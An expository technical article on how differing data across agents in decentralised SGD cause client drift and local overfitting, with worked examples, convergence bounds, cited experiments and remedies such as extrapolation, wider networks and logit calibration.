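# Data heterogeneity in decentralised training: client drift, local overfitting and their remedies

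## Training one model on a network of agents with different data

In decentralised training, several machines train one machine-learning model together without a central server. Each machine, called an agent (or a client, node or worker in some papers), has its own data and its own copy of the model. Each agent trains its copy on its own data and averages it with the copies of a few neighbours. The agents repeat this many thousands of times, in the hope that they all end up with the same good model. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) traces optimisation over such networks back at least to 1984. Training neural networks this way is much more recent, and it is hardest when the agents hold different data.

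A model's parameters form a long list of numbers, x. Write f_i(x) for the loss of agent i, meaning the average error that a model with parameters x makes on that agent's data. The n agents look for one x that minimises the mean of their losses:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ f_i(x), with the sum running over all agents i = 1, …, n.

This formula gives every agent the same weight, whether it holds a hundred examples or a million. The x that minimises f is a compromise between the agents and may be far from the x that suits any one of them best. No agent can compute f by itself, because it has only its own data.

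A central server would make averaging easy, since it could collect every worker's updates and combine them exactly. But Ghaderyan and Werner (2026), in *DPA*, point out that the server can become a communication bottleneck as the number of workers grows, because all traffic runs through it. Training also stops if the server fails, and *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) lists fault tolerance as a benefit of removing it. Privacy is another motive. Lin, Karimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Global Momentum*, consider phones, sensors and hospitals, where the training data never leave the device. Privacy is a weaker reason to remove the server, because a system with a server can also keep the data local, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, cite work on attacks that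 reconstruct data in decentralised learning.

In federated learning, the best-known alternative to decentralised training, a server sends one model to the agents, they train it on their own data, and the server averages the trained models into the next one. The agents therefore start each round from the same model. In decentralised training, each agent averages its model only with those of its neighbours in a communication graph, so agents can start a round from different models, and there is no single global model until someone combines them.

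### One round of DSGD

The basic algorithm is decentralised stochastic gradient descent (DSGD). In each round agent i does the following, at the same time as all the others:

1. It draws a small random batch from its own data.
2. It computes the gradient g_i of the loss on that batch at its current parameters x_i. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. It takes a small step the other way, to x_i − η g_i, where η is the learning rate.
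4. It sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs.
5. It replaces its model with a weighted average of its own result and the ones it has received.

Agent i's new model x_i is Σ_j w_ij (x_j − η g_j), where w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's model, which is zero if the graph has no link between them. Some variants take H > 1 local steps before each exchange.

Steps 4 and 5 are gossip averaging. Repeated on their own over a connected graph, they would bring all models to the network average. However, the gradient steps keep adding disagreement between the models, because each agent computes its gradient on different data, and each gossip step removes only part of that disagreement.

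### The mixing matrix and the mixing rate

The weights w_ij form an n × n mixing matrix W. Most of the theory requires W to be doubly stochastic, meaning that every row and every column sums to 1. The row condition makes each new model a weighted average, and the column condition gives each agent's model the same total weight across the network, so gossip does not change the network average.

The column condition fails if each agent takes the plain mean of its own model and its neighbours' models on a connected graph where some agents have more neighbours than others. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's long-run influence is then proportional to its number of neighbours plus one, so an agent with nine neighbours counts five times as much as an agent with one. This would hardly matter if the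 agents had identical data, but when their data differ, the network trains towards a version of f that gives more weight to the data of well-connected agents. A common remedy is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, under which two linked agents weight each other's models by the smaller of 1/(d_i + 1) and 1/(d_j + 1), where d_i and d_j are their numbers of neighbours, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own model.

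The mixing rate p measures how much one averaging step brings the models together. The step reduces their mean squared distance from their average to at most (1 − p) times its previous value, so all agents agree after one step if p = 1, while the step may not reduce the distance at all if p = 0. For a fixed symmetric W, Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, write p = 1 − λ², where λ is the eigenvalue of W with the second-largest absolute value. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which W scales a particular pattern of values across the agents. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all agents agree, while λ belongs to the disagreement that averaging removes most slowly.

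In a ring, for example, each agent might give weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. *Asynchronous Decentralized Distributed Training of Acoustic Models* (2021) derives the eigenvalues for this case as 1/3 + (2/3) cos(2πk/n) for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1. For 16 agents, the second eigenvalue is about 0.949 and its square is about 0.90, so p is about 0.10. One round of gossip is therefore guaranteed to remove only about a tenth of the squared disagreement. For 32 agents, the second eigenvalue is about 0.987 and p falls to about 0.025. In the worst case, reducing the squared disagreement to one per cent of its starting value takes 45 rounds of pure gossip with 16 agents and about 180 with 32.

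In that worst case, the models on one side of the ring all deviate in one direction and those on the far side deviate in the opposite direction. Neighbours already nearly agree, so averaging changes little. Disagreements that vary sharply between neighbours shrink much faster. If one agent out of 16 deviates and the other 15 agree, the first round of averaging removes 71% of the squared disagreement. This is roughly why Takezawa and colleagues could prove better convergence rates by taking all the eigenvalues into account. Their improvement applies to random gradient noise, however, and the term for differing data still depends on p.

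Koloskova and colleagues give the scaling of p for the three most common graphs in this literature. The last two columns below follow from giving every agent and each of its neighbours equal weight.

| Graph | Neighbours per agent | Scaling of p with n | p for 16 agents | p for 64 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete graph | n − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Torus (square grid with opposite edges joined) | 4 | 1/n | 0.64 | 0.22 |
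| Ring | 2 | 1/n² | 0.099 | 0.0064 |

The ring needs the fewest messages per agent of the three but is by far the slowest to mix, so it is the usual stress test. Some papers use "spectral gap" to mean p and others to mean 1 − |λ|, which for the ring of 16 are 0.099 and 0.051 respectively.

### How to say how different the data are

In a data centre, the operator can reshuffle the data among the machines so that all agents draw from the same distribution. Where the data must stay put, the agents' data can differ in several ways. For example, when hospitals train a shared model to read X-rays, one hospital may see far more pneumonia than the others, so its labels are skewed. Another may use a different scanner, so the same illness looks different in its images. A small clinic may have only a tenth as many images. Surveys such as *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) call these differences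 label, feature and quantity shifts. All three are forms of data heterogeneity, or non-IID data ("IID" stands for "independent and identically distributed").

Experiments mostly vary the labels, because this is easy to do with a standard dataset. The usual tool is the Dirichlet partition, which the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) lists among the most widely used ways to simulate non-IID data. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used it to control the skew with a single number, α. For each agent, they draw a random mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one, and give the agent images in those proportions. All agents get the same mix as α grows without limit, and each agent holds images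 of only one class as α approaches zero. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 agents with 500 images each, so that the labels varied but the quantity did not.

If all agents have the same even mix of ten classes, two images drawn at random from one agent share a label 10% of the time. Under the definition of Hsu and colleagues, which divides α among the classes, the figure is 18% at α = 10, 55% at α = 1 and 92% at α = 0.1. If an experimenter instead gives every class the full α, the figure at α = 0.1 is only 55%, so the same α may mean different amounts of skew in different papers.

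Authors also disagree on what counts as severe heterogeneity. Zhu and colleagues call α = 0.1 high, while Ghaderyan and Werner call it moderate and reserve "strong" for 0.01. Both settings may be more heterogeneous than the data in most applications. Takezawa and colleagues cite empirical studies that found moderate rather than extreme differences in real-world datasets.

Theorems need a quantity that enters the equations, and α does not. They use the gradient dissimilarity ζ², the mean squared distance between the agents' gradients and the global gradient:

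(1/n) Σ ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² for every x.

Suppose two agents train a model with a single parameter x, and their losses are ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². The best x is 1 for the first agent, −1 for the second, and 0 for both together. At any x, the agents' gradients are x − 1 and x + 1, and the global gradient is x. Each agent's gradient is therefore off by 1, so ζ² = 1. If the two minima were at 3 and −3 instead, ζ² would be 9.

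For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, Koloskova and colleagues need the bound to hold only at the global minimum, which is a much weaker condition. If the model is large enough to fit every agent's data perfectly, every agent's gradient is zero at the same point, so this version of ζ² is zero however different the datasets are. A low α therefore does not determine ζ² by itself, because ζ² also depends on the model.

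### Local models, the merged model and two kinds of trouble

During training there are n different models. The local model x_i is the one that agent i holds. The merged model x̄ is the average of the parameters of all agents, which nobody holds unless the agents make a special effort to compute it. The consensus distance Ξ says how far apart things are. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, define its square as

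Ξ² = (1/n) Σ ‖x̄ − x_i‖².

Papers differ in which model they evaluate, which causes much confusion. The convergence theorems of Koloskova and colleagues concern the merged model. Lin and colleagues test each local model on the full test set and report the mean. Ghaderyan and Werner do the same, and separately report results after extra rounds of gossip following training. The merged model and the local models can perform very differently, because merging sometimes produces a far better model than any agent had. A theorem and an accuracy table in the same paper may therefore describe different models.

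The choice of test data matters just as much. Zhu and colleagues distinguish local models' accuracy on their own agents' data from their accuracy on the global distribution. If an agent holds almost only pictures of cats, a model that always answers "cat" is nearly perfect on that agent's data but right one time in ten on a balanced test set with ten classes. Accuracy on the agent's own data is the relevant measure for someone who wants a personalised model, but it is misleading when the goal is to minimise f.

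Two distinct terms describe what goes wrong. The first, client drift, concerns where the parameters move. Koloskova and colleagues use it for the movement of each local model towards the minimum of its own f_i, which may be far from the minimum of f. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* instead applies the term to the average model when it moves away from the optimum. Decentralised training has no server to pull the local models back together. *DECA* (2026), a paper on decentralised fine-tuning of language models, warns that the models can drift apart faster than gossip brings them into agreement, and that training may then become unstable or diverge.

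Local overfitting means that a local model fits its agent's data but loses accuracy on the global distribution, like the model that always answers "cat". Researchers measure drift as a distance between lists of parameters, and local overfitting with a test set. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. Reordering a neural network's hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters a great deal but leaves the answers exactly the same. A small shift in the last layer, however, can be enough to make a model favour the labels in its agent's data.

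### What it costs in accuracy

A 2021 experiment by Lin and colleagues shows the size of the problem. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 agents on a ring. They replaced batch normalisation, a standard layer that often fails when local data differ, with EvoNorm. They tuned the learning rate for each setting and averaged three runs. DSGD reached 89.90% accuracy at α = 10, 88.88% at α = 1 and 74.55% at α = 0.1, compared with 92.18% for centralised training on randomly divided data.

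The comparison with centralised training is not quite fair to DSGD, because the centralised run used momentum (a running average of past gradients that speeds up training) and plain DSGD does not. Comparing DSGD runs with each other avoids this problem. With the same ring and the same network, DSGD lost 15 points when α fell from 10 to 0.1, nearly all of them between α = 1 and α = 0.1. The reported spread across runs also grew, from 0.26 to 2.07 points.

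With 16 agents, the sparse graph alone reduces accuracy much less than skewed labels do. Kong and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the same data distribution for every agent, and a ring of 16 reached 92.40% accuracy, against 92.91% for exact averaging. With 64 agents, the ring fell to 89.58%, against 92.71%. Lin and colleagues used a different training set-up, so the comparison is rough, but the loss they found from skewed labels was about thirty times the half-point loss from the ring of 16.

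## How different local objectives pull the models apart

Client drift follows from the DSGD update. Suppose every agent already holds the model x* that minimises the global loss f. The agents' gradients average to zero there, since otherwise a small step could lower f. The individual gradients are usually not zero, because x* is a compromise and each agent could still lower its own loss by moving. Each agent follows only its own gradient, so it steps away from x*, and only averaging can bring it back. *Decentralized Gradient Tracking with Local Steps* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same thought experiment to explain why it corrects the agents' gradients.

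### Two agents that leave the minimum

Suppose two agents train a model with a single parameter x. Their losses are f_1(x) = ½x² and f_2(x) = (3/2)(x − 4)², which have their minima at x = 0 and x = 4 respectively. The gradients, x and 3(x − 4), cancel at x = 3, the global minimum. Agent 1 has a gradient of 3 there and agent 2 a gradient of −3, so the gradient dissimilarity ζ² is 9.

Both agents start at 3 and take a gradient step with step size η = 0.1, which moves one to 2.7 and the other to 3.3. If each agent then averages the two models, giving each model weight ½, both return to 3, as they do in every later round.

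If each agent now gives weight 0.9 to its own model and 0.1 to the other's, the models stand at 2.76 and 3.24 after mixing, so averaging has removed only a fifth of the distance that the gradient steps created. The next round takes them to 2.58 and 3.37, and the one after that to 2.45 and 3.44. They settle at 1.875 and 3.375, where one gradient step moves agent 1 down by 0.1875 and agent 2 up by the same amount, and mixing exactly undoes both moves. The agents reach these two values wherever they start.

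The mean of the two models is 2.625, which also misses the global minimum at x = 3. The global loss in this example is 3 + (x − 3)², so agent 1 ends 1.27 above the minimum loss, while agent 2 and the merged model both end 0.14 above it. Merging therefore improves considerably on agent 1's model but not on agent 2's.

### Why the average is wrong too

Mixing leaves the mean of the models unchanged, so only the gradients can move it. The mean stops moving when the two agents' gradients cancel. But each agent computes its gradient at its own model, so the gradients that cancel are taken at two different points, 1.875 and 3.375.

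The curvatures determine which way the mean moves. Agent 2's loss curves three times as sharply as agent 1's, so agent 2's gradient changes three times as much per unit of movement. For the gradients to stay in balance, agent 1 has to be three times as far from the global minimum as agent 2. Agent 1 ends 1.125 below the minimum at 3 and agent 2 ends 0.375 above it, so the mean is 0.375 too low.

When the two losses have equal curvature, the two displacements are equal and the mean of the models is the global minimum. With the losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)² from the previous section, and the same weights and step size, the agents settle at 0.286 and −0.286. Their mean is exactly 0, but neither agent holds that model.

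In *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut (2026) extend this reasoning to any number of agents and parameters. They assume that every local loss is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least μ in every direction), that W is fixed and symmetric, and that the step size is constant. Without gradient noise, the models then converge to a fixed point where the local gradients, each taken at its own agent's model, sum to zero. The disagreement at that point is the accumulated effect of all past gradient steps, each weakened by the rounds of mixing since. In the two-agent example, each round multiplies the difference between the models by 0.8, so the accumulated effect is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 times a single step. A step at the fixed point is 0.1 × 1.875 = 0.1875, and four times that is 0.75, the distance of each model from the mean.

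The same sum shows why disagreement is greatest on sparse graphs. On a ring with equal weights, the sum for the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement is about 19 for 16 agents and 77 for 32. On a complete graph with equal weights, it is zero because one round of mixing removes all disagreement.

Versini and colleagues calculate the fixed point exactly for quadratic losses, and to first order in η for other strongly convex losses. Earlier work mostly gave upper bounds, which can be loose. For example, *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Larsson and Michelusi, 2025) gives an upper bound on the distance between the fixed point and the optimum. As Versini and colleagues restate it, the bound on the two agents' combined distance from the optimum is 1.02 when η = 0.01, while the true distance is 0.18.

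### What a smaller step size buys and costs

For the two agents with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and step size η, agent 1 settles at 3/(1 + 6η) and agent 2 at 4 − 1/(1 + 6η). Their mean is 2 + 1/(1 + 6η), which is roughly 3 − 6η when η is small. A step size ten times smaller therefore makes the error of the mean almost ten times smaller, but the agents take about ten times as long to settle.

| Step size η | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Mean | Rounds to come 100 times closer to these values |
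| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.875 | 3.375 | 2.625 | about 26 |
| 0.01 | 2.830 | 3.057 | 2.943 | about 233 |
| 0.001 | 2.982 | 3.006 | 2.994 | about 2,300 |

This trade-off explains two descriptions of DSGD that seem to conflict. Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients*, write that differing data leave DSGD with an error that never vanishes. Other papers prove that DSGD can reach any accuracy. Both are right, because the persistent error comes from using the same step size however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues give this error as proportional to ζ²/(1 − |λ|), omitting constants. The step size must be among the omitted factors, since the error in the table shrinks with it.

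The agents can also reduce the step size as they go. For strongly convex losses with noisy gradients, the mean squared error then falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, according to the survey *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026). With a constant step size, the models converge exponentially fast, but to a point that is not the optimum.

Versini and colleagues remove most of the error without such small steps by running DSGD twice, with step sizes η and η/2, then doubling the second result and subtracting the first. This cancels the part of the error proportional to η. In the two-agent example, the means are 2.625 at η = 0.1 and 2.769 at η = 0.05, and the combination gives 2.913, so the error falls from 0.375 to 0.087. In a noiseless test with 12 agents and a two-parameter logistic regression, the method cut the error from about 10⁻²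 to 10⁻⁴.

The agents must train twice, but they need no information about the graph. The cancellation relies on both runs converging to nearly the same point, which strong convexity guarantees. But two training runs of a neural network can end with quite different parameters, and a weighted difference of those parameters might then be useless.

### How many steps DSGD needs

For neural networks, no formula gives the point where training settles, so theorists instead ask how many steps are enough to reach a given accuracy ε. Koloskova and colleagues bound this number for a broad family of decentralised methods that includes DSGD with H local steps between exchanges. Each bound is a sum of four terms and holds when the step size suits the chosen ε.

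| Term | Non-convex losses (each multiplied by L·F₀) | Strongly convex losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient noise | σ²/(nε²) | σ²/(μnε) |
| Drift from differing data | Hζ/(pε^(3/2)) | √L·Hζ/(μp√ε) |
| Disagreement from noise | σ√(H/p)/ε^(3/2) | √L·σ√(H/p)/(μ√ε) |
| Starting distance | H/(pε) | (LH/(μp))·log(1/ε) |

The noise level σ² is the variance of the random batch gradients, L limits how fast a gradient can change as the parameters change, and F₀ is the initial gap between the loss and its minimum. The table leaves out constant factors and, for strongly convex losses, some logarithms. The accuracy ε is defined differently in each column. For strongly convex losses, it is how far the global loss remains above its minimum. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, it is the squared length of the global gradient, averaged over training. A small gradient shows that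 training has nearly stopped, but the model may still be poor. Both columns apply to the merged model.

The gradient-noise term does not depend on ζ, p or H. It falls as the number of agents grows, because their random errors partly cancel, and it grows faster than the other terms as ε shrinks. In the non-convex case, making ε 100 times smaller multiplies the noise term by 10,000 and the drift term by 1,000. For strongly convex losses, the factors are 100 and 10.

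The drift term is proportional to ζ/p, so sparse graphs and differing data multiply each other's effect. With ζ fixed, the term is about 15 times larger on a ring of 64 agents than on a ring of 16. Taking H local steps has the same effect as dividing p by H, because the bound depends on the two only through p/H. For example, a ring of 16 agents with H = 5 has the same drift term as a graph with p of about 0.02 and a single local step. Liu and colleagues warn that the extra drift can cancel the communication savings expected from local steps.

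A rough calculation shows where the drift term comes from. Disagreement takes about 1/p rounds to fade. Over that time, an agent with unusual data moves its model in much the same direction each round, so the models end up about ηζ/p from their average. Random noise changes direction each round and partly cancels, so it moves the models only about ησ/√p from their average. This is why a small p increases the drift term more than the noise term below it.

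Because of this disagreement, an agent at distance ηζ/p from the average computes a gradient that can be wrong by Lηζ/p. To keep the square of this error below ε, the step size η must be at most p√ε/(Lζ). While the squared gradient is larger than ε, each step lowers the loss by about ηε, so F₀/(ηε) steps are enough. With the largest permitted η, this equals L·F₀·ζ/(pε^(3/2)), the drift term in the table for H = 1.

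The bounds also depend on what one assumes about ζ. No finite ζ² satisfies the previous section's definition in the two-agent example. The gradients there differ from the global gradient by |6 − x|, which grows without limit as x moves away. Any two quadratic losses with unequal curvatures have this problem. In the non-convex case, Koloskova and colleagues therefore let the local gradients grow along with the global one:

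(1/n) Σ ‖∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ ζ² + P‖∇f(x)‖² for every x.

The two-agent example satisfies this with P = 2 and ζ² = 12. For convex losses, only the value at the global minimum matters, and there ζ² = 9. Some older analyses assumed instead that all gradients stay below a fixed size G. Koloskova and colleagues point out that these analyses cannot distinguish similar data from different data, because G bounds the gradients in both cases.

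### Why better analysis cannot remove the drift term

An upper bound may be pessimistic, so Koloskova and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any fixed mixing matrix with p below 1, there are strongly convex losses for which DSGD with one local step needs at least ζ(1 − p)/(p√ε) steps, up to constants and logarithms. These losses have no gradient noise and a curvature of 1 everywhere, so neither noise nor curvature can explain the slowness.

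The construction gives each agent the loss ½(x − y_i)². The targets y_i and the initial models both differ across agents in the pattern that W averages out most slowly. The distance from the average model to the optimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per step, so a larger step size η speeds convergence. But the disagreement between models settles at a level roughly proportional to ηζ/p, so an error below ε requires η to be at most about p√ε/ζ. This limit forces a small step size, and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η.

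However, the lower-bound theorem concerns the errors of the agents' own models, while the upper-bound theorem concerns the merged model. All the curvatures in the lower bound's construction are equal, so its merged model converges exponentially fast to the right answer, like the mean of the agents at 0.286 and −0.286.

In the example with unequal curvatures, the mean settles about 6η below the optimum, so the merged model's loss is about 36η² above the minimum. Keeping this excess below ε requires a step size of at most about √ε/6, so the number of rounds is again proportional to 1/√ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. The example shows that the merged model can have the same dependence on ε, but it covers only a constant step size and is not a general proof.

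The lower bound applies to unmodified DSGD with a fixed W. It does not cover methods in which agents correct their gradients or exchange more than their models.

### A test with 25 agents

Koloskova and colleagues checked these rates on a problem that satisfies all the assumptions. They gave 25 agents least-squares losses with curvatures from 0.04 to 25, and connected them in a ring, a torus or a complete graph. They set ζ² and the gradient noise separately. For every combination, they tuned the step size so that the agents' models reached a mean squared error of 10⁻⁵ in as few steps as possible.

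With strong noise, neither the graph nor ζ² visibly affected the number of steps. Without noise, the error fell exponentially on all three graphs when ζ² = 0. When ζ² was above zero, convergence on the ring and the torus was no longer exponential, and with any fixed step size the error stopped falling before it reached zero. Increasing ζ² tenfold raised the number of steps by a factor of about √10, as the drift term predicts.

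In a second experiment, without noise, they varied the target accuracy ε. The number of steps grew linearly with 1/√ε, and the slope was about 13 times as steep for the ring as for the torus. They report that this matches the ratio of the two graphs' mixing parameters, 0.276 and 0.021. However, those figures are values of 1 − |λ|. Under the previous section's definition, p = 1 − λ², the ratio would be about 11.5. The theorems fix the rate only up to a constant factor, so both ratios are compatible with them, and the near-perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks.

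The experiment is good evidence that the drift term describes how DSGD behaves on strongly convex problems. It provides little evidence about neural networks, because their losses are not convex and convergence in training does not guarantee accuracy on new data.

### When noise hides the drift

As the step size η falls, the squared error from drift shrinks like η², but the variance from gradient noise shrinks only like η, so noise contributes more error when the steps are small enough. Versini and colleagues show that the leading part of this variance is proportional to η/n and does not depend on the graph. This holds for each agent's own model, even without merging the models at the end.

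In the two-agent example, random fluctuations of the mean exceed its bias once the noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of about 1.6 with η = 0.01, or about 0.5 with η = 0.001. For comparison, the gradients at the optimum are 3 and −3.

Drift hidden by gradient noise reappears when the noise falls. Koloskova and colleagues expect this with large batches, which give more accurate gradients. Adding agents has a similar effect, because it averages out noise but not drift. Versini and colleagues saw this in logistic regressions on several graphs, where more agents brought the models closer to the noiseless limit, but on a ring the improvement eventually stopped.

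How long must training last before noise dominates? Researchers call this the transient time, and their answers vary enormously:

- For non-convex losses, the bounds of Koloskova and colleagues give a transient time that scales as n³/(1 − |λ|)⁴. *Decentralized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) arrives at the same scaling when the noise has finite variance. If extreme gradient errors are so common that little more than the mean is finite, the transient time depends on the number of agents and no longer on the graph.
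- For strongly convex losses, an earlier analysis gave n/(1 − |λ|)². *High-Probability Convergence Guarantees of Decentralized SGD* (2025) improves this to the larger of n/(1 − |λ|) and 1/(1 − |λ|)², with a guarantee that holds for a single run with high probability and not just on average.

For a ring of 16, these expressions come to roughly 600 million, 6,200 and 390. They omit constants, including the effects of ζ and σ, so they don't predict actual training time. The sixteenfold improvement between the last two comes from better mathematics alone, which suggests that the non-convex figure may also be far too pessimistic.

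In practice, ordinary batch noise does not seem to protect enough against the effects of differing data. Lin and colleagues trained with random batches, and their ring of 16 still lost 15 points of accuracy when the labels became strongly skewed. Differing data can therefore do harm despite the noise, though accuracy figures cannot show how much of that loss was due to drift in the sense of these theorems.

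### When averaging is perfect

With perfect averaging (p = 1) and one local step (H = 1), every agent starts each round from the same model. The average of their gradients is then an unbiased estimate of the global gradient, so DSGD is equivalent to ordinary training with one large batch, however much the agents' data differ. Koloskova and colleagues show that for H = 1 the drift term in the bounds carries an extra factor of 1 − p, which is zero when averaging is perfect.

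This case is mainly useful as a reference point, because it requires a complete graph or something equivalent, and an exchange after every gradient step. If the agents take several local steps between exchanges, they again compute gradients at different points, and drift returns even with a central server.

### When one model fits everyone's data

Drift also disappears in the long run if a single model minimises every agent's loss, since ζ² is then zero at the optimum. If that model also fits every example, there is no gradient noise at the optimum either, and Koloskova and colleagues prove that DSGD then converges exponentially fast on strongly convex losses.

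Taken literally, that result covers a rather odd situation. Wu, Li and Sun (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Local Updates for Decentralized Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, point out that if every local loss is strongly convex and all have the same minimum, each agent could find it alone, without the network. More realistically, the model is large and each agent has many perfect solutions, only some of which suit every agent.

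Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and two agents have the losses ½(u − 1)² and ½(v − 1)². Any model with u = 1 minimises the first agent's loss, and any model with v = 1 minimises the second's. Only the model with u = v = 1 minimises both, and finding it requires information from both agents because each loss depends on only one parameter.

Wu and colleagues prove that decentralised gradient descent with exact gradients converges exponentially fast in this kind of problem, with no correction for differing data. Instead of convexity, they assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the global gradient is at least 2μ times the remaining loss gap, so training cannot stall at a bad model. They also require the curvatures of the local losses to differ from that of the global loss by less than μ. This condition is demanding, and even the simple example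 with u and v just fails it, because the difference and μ are both ½.

The condition on curvature is unnecessary for linear regression. The number of rounds then grows with δ²/(μ²(1 − |λ|)), where δ is the largest difference in curvature. So differing data still slow the agents down, especially on a sparse graph, but no longer make them converge to the wrong solution.

### How far this applies to real networks

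Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so a shared solution is plausible, but the usual training methods do not quite reach one. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, approaches zero only as the network's outputs grow without limit, so its gradients are never exactly zero for a finite model. Weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, also keeps the network from fitting the data perfectly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the remaining gradients are small enough in practice.

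Jian and Liu (2025), in *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, varied network width. They trained with a central server and 10 agents, took 5 local steps between exchanges, and compared evenly divided data with a skewed Dirichlet partition at α = 0.1. They used fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much the skewed data reduced test accuracy at each width, relative to the narrowest network of each type.

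| Width | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17.4% | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% | – | 18.7% |
| 8 | – | 5.1% | – |
| 16 | 2.0% | – | 14.8% |
| 32 | – | 2.4% | – |

Widening the simpler networks removes nearly all of the loss, but the ResNets still had a loss of 14.8% at 16 times their original width, only 3.9 points less than at 4 times. Greater width also means more communication in decentralised training. Making two adjacent layers 16 times wider multiplies the number of weights between them by 256, and every agent would have to send all of them to its neighbours.

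Jian and Liu also prove that the distance between local and global models shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The proof relies on the parameters of an extremely wide network barely moving during training, which makes the network behave like a linear model. In practical networks, the parameters usually move much more. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they used a system with a server. On a sparse graph, imperfect averaging would add further drift, and the experiments don't measure how much of that drift a wider network would remove.

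A different explanation for mild drift is that ζ measures the wrong thing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) examines how far the agents' combined update moves the model from the optimum. On many real federated tasks the model hardly moved, even where the individual gradients differed widely, because the agents' movements largely cancelled out.

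That helps a system with a server, which combines all the updates in every round, but it helps agents on a sparse graph less. In the pair of agents with equal curvatures, the displacements cancel exactly, yet each agent's model is still off by 0.286.

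## How local models overfit to their own data

With skewed labels, each agent's model predicts the labels in its own data too often and all other labels too rarely. The model's distance from the optimum does not determine which images it gets wrong. The pattern of errors is easiest to see in the network's last layer.

### The output layer favours the labels it sees

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn each image into a list of numbers h, its features. The last layer has a weight vector w_c for each class c, and the score of class c is w_c·h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_c. When an agent takes a gradient step of size η on an image with label y, it adds η(1 − p_y)h to the weights of class y and subtracts η p_c h from the weights of every other class c.

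If an agent has no pictures of trucks, every training step on a cat or a dog lowers its weights for "truck", and no step raises them. The features of different classes usually overlap, partly because common activation functions never output negative numbers, so lowering the truck score on cats also lowers it on trucks. The steps shrink once the model stops predicting "truck" for the agent's own images, but by then the model may hardly ever recognise a truck.

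A class that is merely rare can suffer in the same way. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) compares the ratio of common to rare images with the quantity

D = (1 − p_r)‖h_r‖² / (q_r h_r·h_j).

Here h_r and h_j are the average features of the rare and the common class, and p_r and q_r are the average probabilities that the model gives to the rare class on rare-class and common-class images, respectively. If the ratio is far above D, local training tends to lower the rare class's score on its own images. For an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, D is 18 if the two feature vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5.

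The same paper measured the effect in a system with a server and five clients, using skewed CIFAR-10 data. After 400 rounds, each client trained the same global model on its own data. Accuracy on the classes common in a client's data rose above that of the global model. Local training also overwrote what the client had just received from the others, so accuracy fell far below the global model's on rare classes and almost to zero on classes the client lacked.

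DSGD with one local step leaves less time for local overfitting between exchanges. But on a sparse graph, corrections from distant agents arrive slowly. On a ring of 16 agents, disagreement takes about 1/p ≈ 10 rounds to fade in the worst case, so a bias can build up over about ten gradient steps. An agent's two neighbours may also lack the same classes it does.

The bias makes the agent more accurate on its own data. Suppose 90% of its images are cats and 10% are dogs, and a blurred picture fits both equally well. "Cat" is then the right answer nine times out of ten on this agent's data, but only half the time on balanced data. More images from the same agent would not remove the bias, because they would have the same mix of labels.

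The logit-calibration paper therefore changes the local training loss by subtracting τ/n_c^(1/4) from each client's score for class c, where n_c is the client's number of images of that class and τ sets the strength. With τ = 1, the subtraction is 0.56 for a class with 10 images and 0.18 for a class with 1,000, so the network has to learn a higher raw score for the rare class to fit its labels. For an absent class the subtraction is infinite. Taken literally, this removes the class from the softmax, so local training no longer pushes its output weights down. The method was designed for a server, but it needs only local label counts, so agents on a graph could use it too.

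### Features for absent classes

Correcting the last layer cannot restore a distinction that the features no longer carry. If an agent's data contains only cats and dogs, keeping features that separate trucks from ships does not lower its loss, and its gradient steps can repurpose those parameters. Weight decay also shrinks unused parameters, but with a decay of 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1, halving them would take about 69,000 steps, so overwriting is probably the greater danger.

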